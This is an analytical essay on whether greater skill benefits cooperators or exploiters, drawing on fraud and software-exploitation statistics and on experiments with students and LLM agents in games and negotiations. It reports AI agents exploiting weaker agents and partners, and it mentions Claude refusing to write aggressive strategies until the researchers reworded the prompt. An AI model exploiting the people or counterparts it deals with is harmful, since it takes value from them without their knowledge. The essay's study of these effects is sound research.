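Defenders can sometimes recover money after a theft. According to Security Point Break (2026), an FBI team handled 3,900 cases involving 1.16 billion dollars in 2025 and froze 679 million of it, or 58 per cent. This is a high success rate, but the frozen money equals only about 3 per cent of all reported losses.

The evidence on software flaws looks more encouraging at first. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws publicly recorded that year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new records to people searching for flaws with AI. Yet the number of flaws attackers had exploited was only about 1.4 per cent of the number recorded. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for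 the first half of the year, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of recorded flaws rose by 45 per cent, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10 per cent.

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, so these flaws were no more dangerous than others. The company concludes that giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

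The number of attacks can grow even when the percentage is low, though. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 add up to 884 newly exploited flaws, and the count for 2026 had reached 1,363 by mid-November. Of those, 495 were from the first half of the year and 868 from the next four and a half months. Exploitation therefore appears to have accelerated after VulnCheck wrote its report, although flaws are added to such catalogues when someone notices an attack, which may be long after the attacks began.

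The percentage can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded flaws, because the number recorded has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to file records. The percentage also does not show how many people each exploited flaw harmed, and an attacker who can reach many people needs only one flaw that many of them have not repaired.

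Repairs are often slow. The telecommunications company Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems (described in Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. These medians include flaws that attackers first used years after publication. Of 332 exploited flaws CrowdSec followed, attackers tried 36 per cent within a day and another 27 per cent within a week.

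Defenders also have to deal with false positives. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many reports of flaws that in October 2026 they began handling the less serious ones in public, where more people could help. Cornelißen notes that more than 90 per cent of the reports of recent years fell below the two highest levels of severity. AI makes it easier to find a possible flaw, but someone still has to check the report, write the repair and persuade users to install it. AI may make those steps easier too. Until it does, an attacker who needs one successful attempt gains more from easier searching than a defender who has to complete every step.

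### Measuring whose reach grows faster

We can't tell from total losses whether the average exploiter's reach has grown. Reported losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but each fraudster could have taken 26 per cent more, or there could have been 26 per cent more fraudsters who each took as much as before. Fraud became more profitable per fraudster only in the first case. To distinguish the two, researchers would need the number of active fraudsters and, for each one, the number of attempts, their cost, the proportion that succeed and the average amount taken. They could get some of this from account books that police seize from fraud operations, and banks and email companies could supply the number of attempts they block.

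The same researchers would need comparable figures for honest people, especially how many deals with strangers they complete in a year and how much they gain from each. A simpler measure would be fraud losses as a share of all the money people spend through the same channels. If that spending grew by 10 per cent while losses grew by 26 per cent, losses per euro spent would rise by about 15 per cent, and exploiters as a group would be taking a larger share. But if there were fewer fraudsters, each could become richer even while the share fell.

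For software, the most useful figures would be the number of victims per exploited flaw and the share of exposed systems that owners repair each day. Banks could measure the value of shared warnings by introducing them for a random half of their customers first and comparing the two groups' losses. A similar trial of AI assistants could record what customers lose to fraud and what they gain from additional honest deals.

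## What happens in experiments when players become more capable?

Fraud losses can't show whether swindlers have become more skilful or just more numerous. But in an experiment, researchers choose the players, know roughly how capable each one is and decide what the players can gain from each other. Researchers have run such experiments with students who took an intelligence test and, since 2025, with AI agents built on language models of different strengths.

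To test whether skill benefits cooperators more than exploiters, an experiment has to change the players' skill without changing their disposition to cooperate. The result depends on whether all players improve or only some. A higher total for the whole group is also a different finding from a larger share for some players.

### Students with high and low test scores

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick a Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns. Two days later, students with high scores came to one session and students with low scores to another. In each session they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 45 minutes, changing partners whenever a game ended. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were chosen. The experiment had 792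 participants across all its versions.

Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, there was a 0.75 chance that the same pair would play another.

High and low scorers cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among low scorers. Low scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but put at risk 23 points in each of the three further rounds they could expect on average. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In games where nobody gains by breaking an agreement, both groups kept their agreements equally well.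 The skill that mattered seems to have been sticking to a long-term plan when a small immediate gain is available.

The high scorers were not simply kinder, since both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. And when the chance of another round was only 0.5, both groups cooperated little, except in one session of high scorers. With these payoffs, lasting cooperation is possible in theory if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. Both versions met that threshold, but trusting a stranger was riskier when the chance was 0.5.

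Suppose a partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. A player who trusts a defector gets 12 points instead of 25 in the first round, a loss of 13. With four rounds on average, trusting a cooperator earns 192 points and exploiting one earns 125, a difference of 67. With two rounds on average, the figures are 96 and 75, a difference of 21. Trusting therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 16 per cent in the longer games or 38 per cent in the shorter ones.

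The same researchers also sorted other students by personality. Agreeableness, which includes trust and altruism, and conscientiousness both affected cooperation, but their effects faded as the students gained experience, while the effect of intelligence grew. In this game, skill mattered more than personality in the long run, and it raised players' total earnings.

### Mixing the groups

When everyone in a session has similar scores, players have little chance to exploit a weaker partner. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, therefore compared groups separated by score with mixed groups. They used the same payoffs with 214 participants in Heidelberg, about half of them in mixed groups.

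In the first 20 games, low scorers who played only with each other cooperated about 22 per cent less often than players in mixed groups, and earned about 5.6 points less. High scorers who played only with each other cooperated about 10 per cent more often and earned about 2.5 points more. Across both halves of the population, mixing raised average earnings by about 1.5 points. In later games, high scorers no longer earned significantly less in mixed groups, but low scorers in separate groups still did worse.

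In mixed groups, high scorers were less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected on them than when they played among themselves. The researchers explain this with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategies, and harsh strategies do better as mistakes become more common. Low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups than among themselves, which fits Dafoe and his co-authors' point that skilled cooperators have a reason to teach their partners.

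The Warwick sessions where the researchers had not sorted students by score also showed little sign of exploitation. High scorers earned more than low scorers at first, but the two groups' earnings converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues think this shows that the more intelligent players were not extracting surplus from the others.

However, they had little to gain from exploitation under these payoffs. A player who defected on a cooperator got only 2 points more than by cooperating, while two players who learned to cooperate each gained 23 points a round over mutual defection. In the random-meeting model's terms, the extra takings from exploitation (d) were very small compared with the extra earnings from partnership (g). The result supports the positive-sum argument in that setting, but the researchers didn't test what clever players do when betrayal earns 150.

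The players also didn't know each other's scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed them in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell because high scorers trusted low scorers less. The researchers also tested the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to agree but each prefers a different agreement. When the two agreements were not very unequal, revealing the scores made it harder to reach either, because high scorers knew they were stronger and tried to force the one they preferred. This reduced the players' total payoff.

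### Language models that write strategies

An AI agent's disposition is easier to change than a student's, because a researcher can instruct it to be aggressive. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into code. The strategies played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

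Most cooperative and neutral strategies began by cooperating and then behaved much like TIT FOR TAT, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments. Aggressive ones usually began by defecting. To see which would spread, the researchers simulated populations of twelve players. After everyone had played everyone else, the program copied one player, favouring those who had earned more, and replaced a random player with the copy. It repeated this until only one attitude was left. If all attitudes earned the same and began with four players each, aggression would take over in a third of the populations. In the simulations, it took over in 4 to 19 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt.

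The poor results of aggressive strategies may reflect the models' reluctance to write good ones as well as their skill at writing them. When one early prompt described scientists who could share their findings with a colleague or hide them, Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The refusals stopped after the researchers replaced the scientists with commercial engineers.

### An index of aggressive and cooperative payoffs

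Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and introduced an "index of differential capabilities". The index is the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies divided by the average payoff of its cooperative strategies, both averaged over aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. An index of 1 means both kinds of strategy earn the same, and a lower index means cooperative strategies earn more.

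For GPT-5.4 Mini with the standard prompt, aggressive strategies earned 1.017 against each other, 1.079 against cooperative ones and 1.073 against neutral ones, an average of 1.056. Cooperative strategies earned 1.074, 3.000 and 2.900 against the same three types, an average of 2.325. The index, which is the first average divided by the second, is 0.454, the lowest in the study. These aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, so their opponents retaliated and both sides earned little more than the 1 point each gets for mutual defection.

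With another style of prompt, each model criticised and rewrote its own strategies before play, which raised the index in all four models. The table also shows the change in average payoffs, calculated from the study's results, and how often aggressive strategies took over populations that began with equal numbers of each attitude.

| Model | Index before and after revision | Change in aggressive payoff | Change in cooperative payoff | Aggressive takeovers before and after |
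|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605, 0.913 | +1.06 | +0.28 | 2%, 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514, 0.816 | +0.69 | −0.05 | 2%, 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809, 0.925 | +0.07 | −0.28 | 14%, 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454, 0.577 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 2%, 4% |

The same formula gives a similar result for the two older models. Revision raised the index from about 0.82 to 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o and from about 0.60 to 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third style of prompt, which disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, sometimes matched or exceeded the index from revision. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the disguised version's index was 0.825.

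Cooperative strategies still earned more on average than aggressive ones in every case. But the comparative claim is about gains from skill, and aggressive strategies gained more from revision in all four models. In three of them, revision reduced what cooperative strategies earned. If revision is a skill that everyone acquired at once, the comparative claim appears to fail.

One reason is that cooperators had almost no room to improve. Before revision, every model's cooperative strategies already earned between 2.98 and 3.00 from each other, and the maximum for mutual cooperation is 3. The positive-sum argument relies on skill letting partners create more surplus, but they can't do that in a game with fixed payoffs. Only strategies that had been earning less than 3 could gain much.

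Another reason is that some "aggressive" strategies stopped being exploiters. Before revision, Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies each earned about 1.89 when they met. Afterwards, the aggressive ones earned 2.82 and the cooperative ones 2.77. Under Kalai and Kalai's method, which splits payoffs into a shared part and a rivalrous part, the shared part rose by 0.90 and the rivalrous part by only 0.02. Claude's aggressive strategies also went from earning 1.00 to 2.43 against each other, which they could only have done by cooperating. Before revision, they cooperated on average 56 percentage points less often than the cooperative strategies, and afterwards only 16 points less often.

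Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies also became better at exploitation. In matches between aggressive and cooperative strategies, each side earned about 1.24 before revision. After revision, the aggressive side earned 2.29 and the cooperative side earned 1.47. About 0.64 of the aggressive side's 1.04 gain was shared, and 0.41 was rivalrous.

The takeovers therefore have different consequences. A population made up only of Claude's revised aggressive strategies would earn 2.43 each per round, not far below the 3.00 of its cooperative ones. A population made up only of Gemini Flash's aggressive strategies would earn just 1.49. A high index means that cooperators have lost most of their lead, which could be because exploiters have become more skilful or because they have started to cooperate.

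Revision wasn't purely a gain in skill either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperative strategies earned 2.69 from each other after it, down from 3.00. Zúñiga Bolívar tested only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, so another set might give somewhat different results.

Mistakes helped aggressive strategies, much as harsher play did better among students who made more errors. A strategy that retaliates against every defection will also retaliate against accidental ones. When each action had a one-in-ten chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies took over more of the evenly mixed populations for every model and prompt. When they began with eight of the twelve places, they took over between 52 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected from their numbers alone.

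There is also no clear trend from one generation of models to the next. With the standard prompt, the index was 0.60 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell from 0.82 for ChatGPT-4o to 0.45 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but the newer model is a small version, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of greater capability. Which company made a model was a better predictor of the results than the model's generation. However, Google's two models also differed a lot from each other, and each company's own model turned the strategies into code, so differences in programming may have affected the results.

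### Hundreds of agents

Withholding cooperation in a two-player game punishes only the partner who defected, but in a large group it harms everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in populations of 512 agents. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the agents' strategies under instructions to be either collective or selfish. The agents played in groups of 4 or 64 and could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

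The agents played three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the proceeds equally. In the collective risk game, each player receives a benefit only if at least half the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest a stock that recovers if enough of them show restraint. After each set of games, an agent could copy another agent's model and instruction, and was more likely to do so if that agent had earned more.

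The table shows the average results after about 2,000 such steps. Welfare is on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
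| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, group size directly changes the incentive to contribute. Someone who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Group size also affects how often collective agents play only with each other. If half the population is collective, a collective agent in a group of 4 has a one-in-eight chance that the other three are too. Agents in such groups do very well, and others copy them. With groups of 64, all-collective groups almost never form, so collective agents play alongside selfish ones who earn more.

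The collapse came from imitation rather than a lack of skill. In the resource game, selfish agents earned more in mixed groups, so selfishness spread, even though Claude's and GPT's collective strategies could preserve the stock. Groups made up entirely of either model's collective strategies did well at every size. Gemini's collective strategies were less able, and reached only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64 even with no selfish agents.

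The experiment varied disposition, model and group size, but did not compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that selfishness spreads as agents become more capable. It does show that cooperators can disappear even when they are as skilled as everyone else, if they can't choose their partners or punish a particular defector.

### Better bargainers create more

Negotiators have to find the terms that create the most value, whereas agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't discover a better deal than mutual cooperation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller could make goods for 30 per unit and a buyer could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on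 a quantity and a total payment.

The order quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment divides it. Ignoring uncertainty about sales, an order of 80 units in a strong market creates a surplus of 2,400, while an order of 40 creates 1,200.

In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself, so both sides were equally skilled. The two economists sorted the models into three levels of capability. Efficiency is the share of the possible surplus that the agents achieved.

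| Models | Efficiency | Contracts that lost money for one side | Average rounds | Efficiency after discounting for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Strongest | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |

The strongest models left 1.1 per cent of the surplus unclaimed, compared with 9 per cent for the weakest. This is the best evidence here that greater skill on both sides creates value. But the strongest models also took longer to agree, and the gain disappears if the surplus is discounted for each round of delay. The economists treat this discounting as a stress test, since a round between AI agents takes seconds.

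When an agent accepts a losing contract, the other side usually gains what it loses. In 79 per cent of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Losing contracts were concentrated in two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, negotiated against a copy of itself and made a losing contract 36.2 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore gain a lot from a partner's poor calculation even if it calculates no better itself. As models improve, exploiters gain less from such mistakes.

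Capability explained much less about how the agents divided the surplus. The discount factor that the economists gave each agent had the biggest influence, accounting for about 14 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, while model strength accounted for about 1 per cent. Most of the variation had causes that the experiment did not control.

### When one side has the stronger agent

Negotiations between equally skilled agents may hide an advantage that appears only when a strong agent meets a weak one. So Liang and Xu also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 negotiate with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

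| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Each side gets a larger share by switching to the stronger model, whichever model the other side has. If both switch, the buyer's share falls only from 41.9 to 37.9 per cent, so most of the advantage cancels out. Unequal pairs created no less surplus than equal ones, so the stronger agent gained by taking a larger share of the surplus. If the stronger model costs more to run, the two sides are in the same position as the heirs who each hired a lawyer.

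This advantage did not hold consistently between companies. When the three companies' strongest models negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9 per cent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27.3 per cent as a seller, although it reached 98.7 per cent efficiency when negotiating with itself. An agent that is good at creating surplus can therefore still be poor at keeping it. But none of these matches paired a strong model from one company with a weak one from another, so a large enough gap in capability might still decide how the surplus is divided. It is also unclear whether Qwen lacked bargaining skill or was more inclined to concede.

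In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people had something of their own at stake. The AI company interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, gave each a $100 budget and let AI agents trade for them without further instructions. It ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged the goods from only one run, an all-Opus market with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

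For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable because the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. If the buyer valued the bike at more than $65 in both cases, the extra $27 only moved money from the buyer to the seller.

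Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Stronger agents may find more opportunities for trade, or they may make deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The all-Opus market produced 186 deals, slightly below the average of about 196 across the four markets, which produced 782 in total. The number of deals is only a rough guide to surplus, and Anthropic did not measure how much each person valued what they bought and sold.

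People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed-market run and a Haiku agent in another, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. A sample of 28 could easily miss a moderate preference, but if people generally can't tell when they got a worse deal, they have no reason to replace their agent or avoid a stronger one.

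Anthropic assigned the models randomly, so the price differences are good evidence of skill's effect. Disposition varied only because some participants asked for tough bargaining and others for friendliness. Tough instructions had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for those participants' higher asking prices. For these agents, skill mattered more than being told to be aggressive, although participants chose their own instructions and were all colleagues.

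An agent can also be stronger because it knows more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk that an agent with private knowledge of the other side's limits will use it to extract as much as possible. Huang and colleagues expect greater capability to make such exploitation worse, but their experiments varied the conditions under which agents met and did not compare weaker agents with stronger ones.

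A stronger agent may also lead a weaker one to cooperate, if they meet often enough. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) trained simple learning programs to collect coins. A program gained 1 point for any coin it took, but if the coin belonged to the other program, the other lost 2 points, so their combined score fell by 1. Programs that learned only from their own rewards tended to end up harming each other.

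The three researchers added a program called a Reciprocator, which tracks how much the other player has helped or harmed it. It receives an extra reward for helping a player who has helped it and for harming one who has harmed it. The other player then learns that it will be punished for taking coins and helped for leaving them. Reciprocators led purely self-interested learners to behave in ways that benefited both. But earlier programs learned to exploit the way their opponents learn, so the ability to influence a weaker learner can be used for mutual benefit or for exploitation. The researchers gave Reciprocators a disposition to reciprocate as well as that ability, so their success can't be attributed to skill alone.

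### What the experiments have not measured

None of these experiments compared how much a committed cooperator and a committed exploiter gain from the same increase in skill. They varied different things and support different conclusions.

| Experiment | What varied | Players' skill | What it tells us about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto and colleagues, separate groups | Skill, and disposition in other sessions | Equal | Total |
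| Proto and colleagues, mixed groups | Skill | Unequal | Total and division |
| Lambrecht and colleagues | Knowledge of each other's skill | Unequal | Mainly total |
| Willis and colleagues, two-player games | Disposition, model and prompt | Roughly equal | Total and division |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Disposition and skill together | Roughly equal | Total and division |
| Willis and colleagues, large groups | Disposition, model and group size | Roughly equal | Mainly total |
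| Liang and Xu, copies of one model | Skill | Equal | Total and division |
| Liang and Xu, different models | Skill, and perhaps disposition | Unequal within OpenAI, less clear between companies | Mainly division |
| Anthropic | Skill by lot, disposition by choice | Unequal | Mainly division |
| Zhou and colleagues | Skill and disposition together | Unequal | Total |

CoopEval, the test of contracts and mediators, doesn't fill the gap, because it varied the rules under which agents met rather than their skill.

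A direct test would need exploiters who remain exploiters when they become more skilled. Researchers could check this by measuring agents' behavior, such as how much of their income comes from the rivalrous part of the payoffs, instead of relying on the word "aggressive" in a prompt. They would then give cooperators and exploiters the same upgrade, first one agent at a time and then all together, and compare the gains. They would also have to vary the share of cooperators in the population, since the condition d < pg depends on it. Zúñiga Bolívar's index gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents, a mixture that few real populations are likely to have.

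The agents would also need a task hard enough for greater skill to increase the surplus, such as designing a joint project with many possible plans. A game in which cooperators already earn the maximum can't show how much they would gain from more skill, and the strongest models in the bargaining experiment were also close to the maximum.

The exploiters in these experiments were limited too. They could take only what was at stake in the current game or deal, while a real swindler may take someone's life savings. They also couldn't approach a thousand victims in the time a cooperator completed one partnership. Researchers could add both features to a simulated market by giving agents savings from earlier rounds and letting some contact many others at once. Until someone does, we can't learn from experiments how much skill benefits the kind of exploiter that most threatens the argument.
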